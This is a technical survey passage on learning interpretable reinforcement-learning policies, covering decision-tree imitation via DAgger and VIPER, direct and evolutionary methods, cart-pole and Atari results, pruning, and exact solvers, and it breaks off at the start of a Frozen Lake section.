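# Imitation learning, direct reinforcement learning and evolutionary methods for learning interpretable policies

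## Transparent policies and the three ways of learning them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. It learns a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have mostly stored that rule in a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the rule from the weights. A smaller line of work seeks transparent policies, which a person can read in full and follow by hand, such as a decision tree with a handful of tests, a short equation or a few lines of code. There are three broad ways to learn one. A researcher can train a neural network first and then fit a small policy to the network's choices (imitation learning), train the small policy directly on reward (direct reinforcement learning), or keep a population of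 small policies and create new ones from those that score best (an evolutionary method).

### The cart-pole task

Cart-pole is the usual toy problem. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a track, and at every time step the agent pushes the cart left or right. In the version that Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents, each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the best possible score is 500.

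The agent receives the state as four numbers: cart position $x$, cart velocity $v$, pole angle $\theta$ and the pole's angular velocity $\omega$, with positive values pointing right. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives the standard formal framework, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a transition function $T(s,a)$ that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a distribution $T_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include the two velocities, because the positions alone don't show whether the pole is falling or rising.

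A policy $\pi$ collects rewards over time, and their sum is the return. Its expected value is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\pi(s_t))\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$ the return in cart-pole is just the number of steps before the episode ends. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ onwards. The Q-function then gives the expected return of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards:

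$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

with $s'$ the next state. Take a competent policy and a nearly upright pole. The Q-values of the two pushes hardly differ, because the next push can repair a mistake. With the pole already leaning and falling to the right, a push to the left may lose the episode, and the two values lie far apart. Some decisions matter much more than others, and the Q-function puts a number on how much.

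### One behaviour in four notations

Custode and Iacca (2020), in *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees*, produced two very small policies for this task. One of them is an axis-aligned tree, in which every test compares a single feature with a threshold:

```
ω < 0.074 ?
├─ yes:  θ < 0.022 ?
│        ├─ yes:  push left
│        └─ no:   push right
└─ no:   push right
```

The policy pushes the cart right if the pole is rotating rightwards at 0.074 radians per second or more, or is leaning right by at least 0.022 radians (a bit over one degree). Otherwise it pushes the cart left. It does not use the cart's position or velocity.

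The other policy is an oblique tree, whose tests compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. It has only one test. With the signs turned round for easier reading, the rule is to push right when

$$0.274x+0.543v+0.904\theta+0.559\omega>0.169,$$

and left otherwise. Both trees scored a perfect 500 in all 100 test episodes. They are not equally good, though, because the 500-step limit hides the difference. When Custode and Iacca raised the limit to 10,000 steps, the best axis-aligned tree lasted about 3,270 on average, while the oblique trees from eight of ten runs lasted the full 10,000 every time. A likely reason is that a rule without $x$ and $v$ in it cannot correct a slow drift of the cart.

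Moving the threshold to the left-hand side turns the oblique test into an equation, $u=0.274x+0.543v+0.904\theta+0.559\omega-0.169$, where the sign of $u$ gives the direction of the push. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) used equations whose output is the force itself, so that a small lean gets a small push. Its shortest policy, $u=\text{velocity}$, had a single symbol and was for the mountain-car task, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Pushing the car whichever way it is already moving gets it to the top.

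As a short program, the axis-aligned tree becomes:

```
def policy(x, v, theta, omega):
    if omega < 0.074 and theta < 0.022:
        return LEFT
    return RIGHT
```

A loop like the one in Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* calls this function once per step, passes the action to the simulator and receives the next state and the reward. A program this short is just a decision tree written as code. It is more than that once it has intermediate variables, arithmetic, or a memory of earlier states.

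Trees, equations and programs are readable for different reasons. With a tree, a reader follows one path and can ignore the rest. An equation shows in one line which quantities matter, in which direction and how strongly. A program gives an order of steps. The notation also affects how long the description of a given behaviour is. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) illustrates this with a cart-pole rule that only checks whether $0.11v<0.87\theta$. The boundary between the two actions is a slanted line, which a decision tree four levels deep could only approximate with a staircase. By contrast, a rule such as "push right if either of two conditions holds" is natural in a tree but clumsy in plain arithmetic.

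### Measuring size

The simplest measures for a tree are its depth, which is the longest path from the root to a leaf, and its number of nodes or leaves. A full tree of depth $d$ has $2^d-1$ tests and $2^d$ leaves, but any one decision uses only $d$ tests. So a full tree of depth 10 takes seconds to follow once and perhaps an afternoon to read. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure the effort of following a policy and the effort of reading it separately. They rewrite every policy as plain sequential code, then use the time to compute one action as a proxy for the first and the code's size in bytes as a proxy for the second.

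Hein and colleagues measure an equation's complexity by adding up points for its symbols: 1 for a variable, a constant, an addition, a subtraction or a multiplication, 2 for a division, 4 for a logical "and" or "or", and 5 for an "if". On that scale, the cart-pole equation for $u$ above scores 17. The neural network they trained on their own cart-pole task, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, scores 2,471.

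The weights in such a count are somebody's opinion. Custode and Iacca use

$$M=-0.2+0.2\,l+0.5\,n_o+3.4\,n_{nao}+4.5\,n_{naoc},$$

where $l$ is the number of symbols, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_{nao}$ the number of non-arithmetical operations (comparisons, for instance) and $n_{naoc}$ the number of times such operations are directly nested. The axis-aligned tree scores 35.6 and the oblique one 24.1, so by this formula the oblique tree is the simpler of the two. Yet the user studies that Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues cite found ordinary trees easier to understand than oblique ones. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also appeals to human studies in favour of trees, and treats a smaller tree as a more interpretable one. Within a single class that seems safe enough. Across classes, a size score settles very little.

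How small a policy can be depends on the task. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, got near-optimal cart-pole scores from trees with four leaves. A harder variant, in which the pole starts hanging down and the agent must swing it up, needed between 64 and 128 leaves. They concede that even a tree of about 30 leaves for this variant may be too large to interpret exactly, but they could still read parts of it and see that the branches for the left and right ends of the track mirror each other.

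### A readable policy or an explanation of an unreadable one

With a transparent policy, the model that people read is the same one that chooses the actions. The alternative is to run a neural network and explain its decisions afterwards, for example with a saliency map, which highlights the inputs that most affected a decision, or with a simple linear model that imitates the network around one state. Kohler, Akrour and Preux point out that these explanations are approximations and can misdescribe what the network computes. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees* (da Costa, 2025) reproduces an example from image recognition that uses saliency maps for a photograph of a husky. One map shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another the evidence for "transverse flute", but the flute map does not explain why a network would make that mistake.

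This section uses the term "transparent" because researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. For da Costa, "interpretable" means readable from the start and "explainable" means explained afterwards, whereas Shahrzad and colleagues reserve "explainable" for models with transparent inner workings.

A tree fitted to a network is an after-the-fact explanation if the network still chooses the actions, and the explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree. If the tree replaces the network, it is a transparent policy, and a disagreement can at worst lower the return. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classed such trees as after-the-fact approximations and found no general interpretable method that performed well in deep reinforcement learning. Later results only partly support that finding. Four years later, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues distilled neural networks into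 roughly 40,000 smaller policies, including linear rules, trees and compact networks. These almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks, but on average they performed worse on simulated robots and Atari games.

### Why ordinary gradient training fails

To train a neural network, a program computes how the objective would change with each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the objective. This doesn't work for a hard test like the root of the tree above, which is a function that equals 1 if $\omega<b$ and 0 otherwise. Its derivative with respect to the threshold $b$ is zero everywhere except at $\omega=b$, where it doesn't exist, so it never shows which way to move $b$. For example, moving $b$ from 0.074 to 0.075 leaves nearly every state on the same side of the test, with the same action, but a state with $\omega=0.0745$ switches abruptly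 to the other branch.

The return may well vary smoothly with $b$ when averaged over many random starts. But backpropagation, which computes gradients in a network, multiplies derivatives along the chain of computation, so a single zero derivative makes the whole product zero. The choice of feature is an even bigger problem for this method, because there is no halfway point between a test on $\omega$ and a test on $\theta$.

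One way around this is to replace the test with a smooth curve during training, so that a state might go 70% down one branch and 30% down the other, and to restore the hard test afterward. Vos and Verwer note that the return usually drops significantly at this last step. Equations have only part of this problem, because their coefficients have derivatives but the choice of which symbols to include does not.

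Trying every structure isn't feasible either. Suppose a tree for cart-pole may test any of the four features against any of ten thresholds, which makes 40 possible tests. A full tree of depth 2 has three tests and four leaves with two possible actions each, so there are $40^3\cdot2^4$ trees, about a million, and a computer could score them all. At depth 3 the count is $40^7\cdot2^8$, about 42 trillion, and at depth 4 it is about $7\times10^{28}$. Many of these trees behave identically, but removing the duplicates would still leave too many to score.

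Ordinary tree-fitting software handles such numbers by choosing one test at a time on a fixed table of examples. An MDP has no fixed table. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) explains that an action chosen in one state changes which states come later, so the value of a test in one part of the tree depends on the rest of the tree.

### Three objectives and a yardstick

Let $\Pi$ be the policy class, for example all axis-aligned trees of depth 3. Imitation learning gets around the missing table by making one. A teacher $\pi_T$, usually a neural network, labels states with its actions, and the student is the policy in the class that disagrees with it least:

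$$\hat\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\,w(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s)\neq\pi_T(s)\}\,\big].$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of states used for the comparison, $w(s)$ is the weight of a mistake in state $s$, and the bold 1 equals one when the actions differ and zero when they agree. Imitation methods differ mainly in their choice of $d$ and $w$. DAgger collects states that the student itself visits, and VIPER also weights them by how much a wrong action would reduce the return. The formula does not include the student's return $J(\pi)$, so reward affects the student only through the teacher.

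Direct reinforcement learning puts it back:

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi).$$

This is the objective one actually cares about, and the previous pages of trouble with derivatives and counting all attach to it.

An evolutionary method starts from a random population $P_0$, scores every member, keeps and recombines the better ones, adds random changes, and repeats for $G$ generations. It returns the best candidate it has met:

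$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in P_0\cup\dots\cup P_G}F(\pi),\qquad F(\pi)=\sum_{s\in S_0}p(s)\,\mathcal{R}(s,\pi).$$

The fitness $F$, in the form that Hein and colleagues use, is the return $\mathcal{R}(s,\pi)$ averaged over a set of starting states $S_0$ with weights $p(s)$. With that choice, evolution and direct reinforcement learning have the same target but differ in how they get from one candidate to the next. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward after each action to work out which decisions were good, while evolution can work with only the total reward for each candidate. Da Costa argues that this suits trees well, because it is easy to run a tree and add up its rewards but hard to know which change would improve it.

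These three approaches can overlap. Custode and Iacca evolve the tests in their decision trees but use Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to choose the actions at the leaves. An evolutionary method can also measure fitness by agreement with a teacher, which makes it a form of imitation learning.

Exact optimisation solves the same problem as direct reinforcement learning, $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)$, and also proves that no policy in the class does better. To do this, the solver needs the whole MDP as input, including every transition probability and reward, which a learning agent doesn't have. It is also limited to small problems. According to Xiong and colleagues, an earlier exact solver handles roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and trees up to about five to seven levels deep. Cart-pole has four continuous features, so its states can't even be listed. Exact optimisation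 is mainly useful here as a benchmark that shows how well the best readable policy can perform on small, known problems.

### What to compare

Sample efficiency is the number of environment steps a method needs to reach a given return. The count has to include any steps used to train a teacher and separate real steps from simulated ones. For cart-pole, Hein and colleagues recorded 10,000 real transitions, fitted a world model (a learned predictor of the environment) to them, and tested all their candidate equations on the model. This took a lot of computation but no further steps on the real system.

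Optimality within the class asks how close the learned policy comes to the best policy of the allowed size. Papers more often report the distance to a neural network, which mixes two different losses. If $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy of any kind,

$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)=\Big[J(\pi^{*})-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)\Big]+\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the loss from requiring a small policy, and no learning method can reduce it. The second is the loss due to the method itself, which for a copied policy is the imitation gap. Xiong and colleagues explain that this gap can arise when a small tree uses up its few tests on reproducing the teacher's choices in states that contribute little to the return. The two brackets are hard to tell apart without an exact solver, except in cases such as cart-pole with its 500-step limit, where a tree with two tests reaches the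 maximum return and the first bracket is therefore zero.

The methods also differ in the policy structures they can learn. Imitation needs an algorithm that fits the policy class to labelled examples, and such algorithms are plentiful for trees and linear rules but scarcer for programs. Gradient methods for trees often fix the tree's shape in advance and learn only its tests and outputs, so they cannot discover that one branch needs five tests and another none. Evolution requires only that a candidate can be written down, altered and scored, so it can produce policies with exponents or comparisons between features, as well as whole programs.

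A search can fail to find a structure even when its search space includes it. On mountain car, Custode and Iacca solved the task in seven of ten runs when searching over axis-aligned trees but in four of ten when searching over oblique trees, even though every axis-aligned tree is also an oblique tree with all but one weight in each test set to zero. They suspect that their encoding made simple one-feature tests hard to find, since the search picked each weight from a fine grid between −1 and 1 and would rarely pick exactly zero.

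## VIPER: copying a neural network into a decision tree

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. The teacher plays some episodes, and a researcher records each state with the teacher's action, then trains the student as a classifier that predicts the action from the state. Standard software can fit a decision tree to this data in one call. The usual algorithm, CART, picks the test that best separates the teacher's actions, splits the data in two, and repeats this on each part until the tree reaches its size limit.

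The table holds only states that the teacher reaches. A good cart-pole network rarely lets the pole lean far, so the table has almost no examples of what to do at eight degrees. The student's own small mistakes still take it there, and its choices are then guesses. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard result. If an episode lasts $H$ steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the teacher's states, then the student's expected loss over the episode can exceed the teacher's by up to $H^2\varepsilon$. The bound is quadratic in $H$ because the student has $H$ chances to make a first mistake and may then choose wrongly for the rest of the episode. With $H=500$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 250, or half the maximum loss for an episode.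 In some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of $H$.

Ross and colleagues saw this happen in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a student learned to steer on a floating track from a human player's laps. More laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and the student could not learn from them how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The student sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and got stuck there.

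### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects labels in the states that the student reaches:

1. Let the teacher play some episodes and fit a first student to its actions.
2. Let the student play, and record the states it visits.
3. Look up the teacher's action in each of those states. The student keeps the controls, and the teacher only supplies labels.
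4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. Fit a new student to the pooled data and return to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, test all the students and keep the best.

Optionally, the teacher controls a shrinking fraction of the steps in early rounds, so that a bad first student doesn't fill the table with useless states. This made little difference in Mario, where the average distance per stage was 3,030 with teacher control and 2,980 without, on stages about 4,250 units long. On the kart track, with one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, the student never fell off after 15 rounds.

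DAgger needs a teacher that can label any state on demand, thousands of times. This is a lot of work for a person, but a trained network can do it with little compute, so DAgger is well suited to distillation.

DAgger also collects more labels than a single round of cloning, which could explain the gain by itself. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of the number of labels from the effect of which states are labeled, using a robotics task. With 26,373 labels on the teacher's states, the student succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes, and increasing the number of labels to 111,555 raised this to 78.8%. With 26,373 labels on states that students had visited, it succeeded in 87.8%. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from labeling states that students had visited.

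The guarantee for DAgger rests on an identity that also explains VIPER. Imagine a hybrid policy in which the student acts for the first few steps and the teacher for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the return by the cost of one student action, with the teacher in charge afterwards. Adding up these changes over the whole episode gives

$$J(\pi_T)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{t}_{\hat\pi}}\Big[Q^{\pi_T}(s,\pi_T(s))-Q^{\pi_T}(s,\hat\pi(s))\Big],$$

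where $d^t_{\hat\pi}$ is the distribution of states that the student reaches at step $t$. The bracket is zero wherever the two policies agree. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can cost. Ross and colleagues' bound, with the signs turned round because they count costs and not rewards, is then

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_T)-u\,H\,\varepsilon_N-O(1),\qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

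Here $\ell$ is the training loss, which is at least 1 wherever student and teacher disagree, and $d_{\pi_i}$ is the distribution of states visited in round $i$. $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class $\Pi$ achieves over all the rounds. The $O(1)$ remainder doesn't grow with the episode's length if $N$ is roughly $uH$ or more. The bound holds for at least one of the $N$ students, which is why VIPER tests them at the end.

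If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to $H$. But $u$ can be as large as $H$ if one wrong push drops the pole, and the loss can then grow with $H^2$ again. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so for trees DAgger is a heuristic, though one that has worked well in practice.

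### Weighting states by the price of a mistake

The number $u$ is a crude summary, because it charges every disagreement at the price of the worst one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, had teachers that could supply Q-values as well as actions, and so could price each state separately. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives a state the weight

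$$w(s)=V^{\pi_T}(s)-\min_a Q^{\pi_T}(s,a),$$

which is the bracket in the identity above for the worst available action. With two actions, as in cart-pole, this is exactly what a mistake costs. With more actions it can overcharge, because the student's wrong action may not be the worst one.

VIPER follows DAgger until the data is pooled. It then draws a fresh dataset from the pool at random, picking each pair with probability proportional to its weight, and fits a tree to that dataset with CART. The resampling lets the weights take effect without any change to CART. After $N$ rounds, VIPER returns the tree that does best in validation, because a later tree is not reliably better than an earlier one. Bastani and colleagues call the version with a convex loss Q-DAgger, and they prove a bound for it like DAgger's but without the factor $u$, since $\varepsilon_N$ now includes the weights. When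 a teacher outputs action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

A made-up example with two states shows the effect. At each step, a vehicle has a 90% chance of being on an open road and a 10% chance of being on a narrow ledge, regardless of what it did before. On the road, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 0.9. On the ledge, going right earns 1, while going left earns nothing and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The teacher goes left on the road and right on the ledge, so it earns 1 at every step, and its value in either state is $1/(1-0.9)=10$.

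| State | Teacher's action | Q-value of the other action | Weight | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | left | $0.9+0.9\cdot10=9.9$ | 0.1 | 90% |
| Ledge | right | 0 | 10 | 10% |

Now suppose the student is a tree with a single leaf, so it must take the same action in every state. Of 100 recorded steps, 90 are labelled "left" and 10 "right". DAgger gives the leaf the majority label, "left". Further rounds change nothing, because the states appear in the same proportions whatever the student does. VIPER gives the road states a total weight of $90\cdot0.1=9$ and the ledge states $10\cdot10=100$. About 92% of the resampled data then come from the ledge, so the leaf becomes "right".

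Always going left has a return of $0.9/(1-0.81)\approx4.7$ and always going right has a return of $0.91/(1-0.9)=9.1$, so the tree that agrees with the teacher in a tenth of the states earns almost twice as much as the one that agrees in nine tenths. A tree with one test could separate road from ledge and copy the teacher perfectly, with or without weights. The weights matter when the tree has too few tests to copy the teacher in every state.

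Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, a chain of states with two student policies. The first disagrees with the teacher in a share of states that shrinks toward zero as the chain grows, yet it earns no reward. The second disagrees in a fixed share of states, and its reward stays within one point of the teacher's at any chain length.

### Pong, cart-pole and what a solver could prove

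For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues described the state by the ball's position and velocity and the motion of the player's paddle, in place of the raw pixels. The teacher was a deep Q-network, a neural network trained to predict Q-values, and it won every game 21 to 0. After 80 rounds of 10 episodes, VIPER produced a tree that did the same. They also recorded the smallest tree with which each method reached a given score:

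| Pong score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

On a variant of cart-pole that ends after 200 steps, a VIPER tree with just three nodes, one test and two leaves, achieved the full score. A tree trained alongside a Q-function on reward alone, using fitted Q iteration, reached only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the VIPER tree needed 9,757 nodes to reach a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

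The aim of VIPER was verification, meaning mathematical proof that a policy has some property. Trees with 769 or 9,757 nodes are too large for a person to read, but they can still be convenient for a computer to check. Each leaf assigns a single action to a box-shaped region of states. If the physics is linear in each region, a finite list of linear inequalities describes the behaviour of the whole system, and a solver can check whether any combination of them leads to failure.

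Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check a VIPER tree for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in fifty test games. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, where the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The tree was simple enough to repair by hand, so they added a test at the top with a safer action for that region. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses.

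The other proofs are narrower. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used the solver to prove that the pole stays near upright for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. To prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to its target, they needed a different teacher, because a policy can score 200 without being stable. They had no model of the game for full Pong, so they computed how far a state can change before the policy's action changes. This took under three seconds for each of five states with the tree. With a neural network, a specialised tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

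### A student too small for its teacher

In both bounds, $\varepsilon_N$ is a minimum over the student class. It can fall to zero if some policy in the class can reproduce the teacher. Otherwise, it stays above some positive value that neither more data nor more rounds will lower.

In the road-and-ledge example, a one-leaf tree can agree with the teacher at most 90% of the time, so the unweighted $\varepsilon_N$ never drops below 0.1. One mistake can reduce the return by up to 10, and a discount of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about 10 steps. DAgger's bound therefore permits a loss of $10\cdot10\cdot0.1=10$, which is the teacher's entire return. The weighted loss of always going right is $0.9\cdot0.1=0.09$ per step, or 0.9 over ten steps, which is exactly the difference between 10 and 9.1. The weighted loss is far more informative, but it won't shrink either.

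In this example "always right" happens to be the best one-leaf policy, so the imitation gap is zero. The gap isn't zero in general, and the next section measures it on a small grid world. VIPER's weights come from $Q^{\pi_T}$, which assumes that the teacher takes over after a mistake, but a deployed tree has no teacher. If the quickest route runs through a narrow corridor that a network can steer through but a four-leaf tree cannot, the tree would do better to go the long way round. VIPER's weights still favour copying the turn into the corridor, because that turn is correct for the teacher.

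*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyses this situation, with the similar example of a robot that can bring a peg up to a hole but cannot insert it. "Misspecification" means that the student class doesn't contain the teacher. The paper separates the resulting error from the errors due to limited data and imperfect optimisation, which more effort can reduce. It also applies an earlier worst-case result that for a class of $C$ policies, there are decision problems in which any algorithm needs on the order of $C$ queries, either to the teacher's Q-function or to a simulator, to come reasonably close to the best return. VIPER has access to such a Q-function, but in the worst case, searching the 42 trillion depth-3 cart-pole trees counted earlier would still take roughly as many queries as there are trees.

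Real tasks are presumably easier than the worst case, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a condition under which they are. In the states that the teacher visits, choosing the best action in each state may offer more improvement than the best policy in the class. If the difference is bounded by a constant, their algorithm's loss is proportional to $H$ rather than $H^2$. They recommend practising from states that a good policy within the class would visit, not only from the teacher's states. That sounds right for a small tree, though their experiments used simulated robots and did not involve trees.

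In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how error grows with the episode length $H$, measuring error as the distance between the whole episodes that student and teacher produce. When the policy class contains the teacher, cloning with a logarithmic loss has an error that doesn't grow with $H$, which is much better than the old $H^2\varepsilon$ bound suggests. When the class lacks the teacher, the squared distance can be $H$ times that of the best student in the class. No method that only adds up a loss per step can avoid this factor in general, and the result also covers some interactive methods. The proof has limited relevance to trees because it gives every time step a separate policy, whereas a tree applies the same tests at every step, and because the mismatch between class and teacher in its construction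 is exponentially small.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. Its algorithm, OVI, labels the states the student visits, as DAgger does, but fits value functions instead of actions, so the student uses no capacity on arbitrary details such as how the teacher breaks ties between equally good actions. The paper proves that OVI can match the teacher's return whenever the student's class can represent the teacher's Q-function, even if the class cannot represent the teacher's policy. This is impossible in general without interaction. In four control tasks, the teacher had two layers of 64 neurons and the students had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well at 64 neurons and got worse as the student shrank, while OVI still did well at 2.

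All of those students were neural networks. A decision tree might learn better from the teacher's actions than from its estimates of expected return. A tree can balance the pole with one test, but it would need many leaves to approximate the expected return of each push, which varies smoothly with the state.

### Forty thousand copies

The evidence for VIPER came from a handful of tasks, whereas the 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues covers 16: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games described by the positions of objects. Kohler and colleagues used networks from a public collection as teachers and trained 15 kinds of student by cloning, DAgger or Q-DAgger, with 50,000 or 100,000 environment steps. The students were linear rules, axis-aligned and oblique trees in five sizes from 4 to 128 nodes, and networks ranging from two layers of 2 neurons to two layers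 of 16.

Cloning did worse than DAgger in every comparison. Q-DAgger did best on the Atari games. DAgger did best on the robots, where Q-DAgger could not be used because it needs discrete actions and a teacher with a Q-function. The evidence against cloning is much stronger than the evidence for Q-DAgger, because about 35,000 of the policies are for classic control and only about 400 are for Atari, with five runs of each method.

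To test whether more readable policies get less reward, Kohler and colleagues took the best policy of each kind for each task and ran it on 100 new episodes, to rule out lucky scores in training. The result depended on the task. In Lunar Lander, policies could be made simpler up to a point without losing return, and a small network was the best compromise. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and the most complicated students failed while simpler ones succeeded, perhaps because a small policy cannot copy the teacher's quirks. In Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state features, no student reached the score needed to solve the game. The number of state features was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be.

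### Oblique tests

Some of the difficulty on Atari comes from the form of the tests. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the decisions of a Pong network and found that many boundaries between actions were slanted. Their system, INTERPRETER, gives CART the difference of every pair of features as extra inputs, so a test can check whether $x_i-x_j$ is below a threshold. This is a limited kind of oblique tree, with two features per test and weights of 1 and −1, but it stays easy to read because the difference between two positions is a distance. The difference between an object's present and previous position is its velocity, which VIPER's version of Pong had supplied directly.

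The drawback is a table with roughly $p^2$ columns for $p$ features. INTERPRETER keeps the table manageable by first dropping features that never change, such as ladder positions. It then writes the finished tree as a Python program.

With at most 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. Axis-aligned trees did not come close, even with many nodes. On the robot tasks, INTERPRETER matched the teacher on the half-cheetah and a swimmer but failed on a walker and a hopper. Kohler and colleagues also tested VIPER's central claim on the original Atari Pong and found that trees of a given size did about equally well with DAgger and Q-DAgger. They suggest that the teacher's Q-values may have been poor, that oblique tests may remove the advantage, or that the result may depend on whether one limits a tree's leaves or its depth. The tenfold saving in nodes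 from 2018 is therefore best taken as a result for one set-up, and the general case for weighting depends more on the theory.

The programs were also easy to correct. Seaquest gives no reward for bringing rescued divers to the surface, so neither the network nor the tree learned to do it reliably. Adding one line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver aboard raised the share of episodes with a rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, which almost always moves with the ball. Using the ball's height instead kept the program working in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. In a user study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy the most understandable of four, but the study covered only one game and its participants were not representative of the public.

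### Pruning the copy

Another way to get a small tree is to distil a large one and then prune it. Ringer and Tokic, in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compare three ways of shrinking them. One limits the depth. Another stops splitting where nearly all the recorded states already have the same action. The third runs the policy, counts how often it passes through each node, and tries removing the least-visited nodes in batches. If the return falls by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm halves the batch and tries again, which isolates the few nodes it must keep. After every cut, a clean-up step merges neighbouring leaves with the same action.

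The method that checks the return did best on most tasks. That fits the road-and-ledge example, where the most important state is one the policy seldom visits. On cart-pole, the method cut the tree to six leaves without lowering the return. On most tasks, the return changed little as the tree shrank, then fell sharply below a certain size.

Some of the starting trees were poor copies. The half-cheetah tree had a return of 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and the walker tree had 1,815 against 3,917. INTERPRETER succeeded on the half-cheetah, and Ringer and Tokic's tree may have done worse because they fitted ordinary trees without the difference features. In Lunar Lander the tree did better than the network, 233 to 149.

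In their results for the continuous version of Lunar Lander, where the engines take any level of thrust, the score did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. The tree scored 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116, and 206.4 with 32. The standard deviations are around 100, so some of this variation is noise, and the tree with the highest score will sometimes just be a lucky one. Pruning goes beyond pure imitation because it uses return to decide which cuts to keep. But it can only remove tests already in the tree, so it cannot put a better one at the root. A better tree with 32 leaves may well exist, and finding out how much better requires a solver that can search all trees of that size.

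## Frozen Lake: the copied tree against the best possible tree

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Vos and Verwer built OMDT, a solver of this kind for trees up to a chosen depth. On small problems, where OMDT can finish its proof of optimality, one can measure the imitation gap.

### Counting visits

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and it can solve any finite MDP. The usual version has one variable per state, the state's value. Those variables don't show directly which action the policy takes, so it is hard to add the condition that the policy must be a tree. Vos and Verwer therefore use the dual program, which has the same optimum but different variables. Each variable $x_{s,a}$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted:

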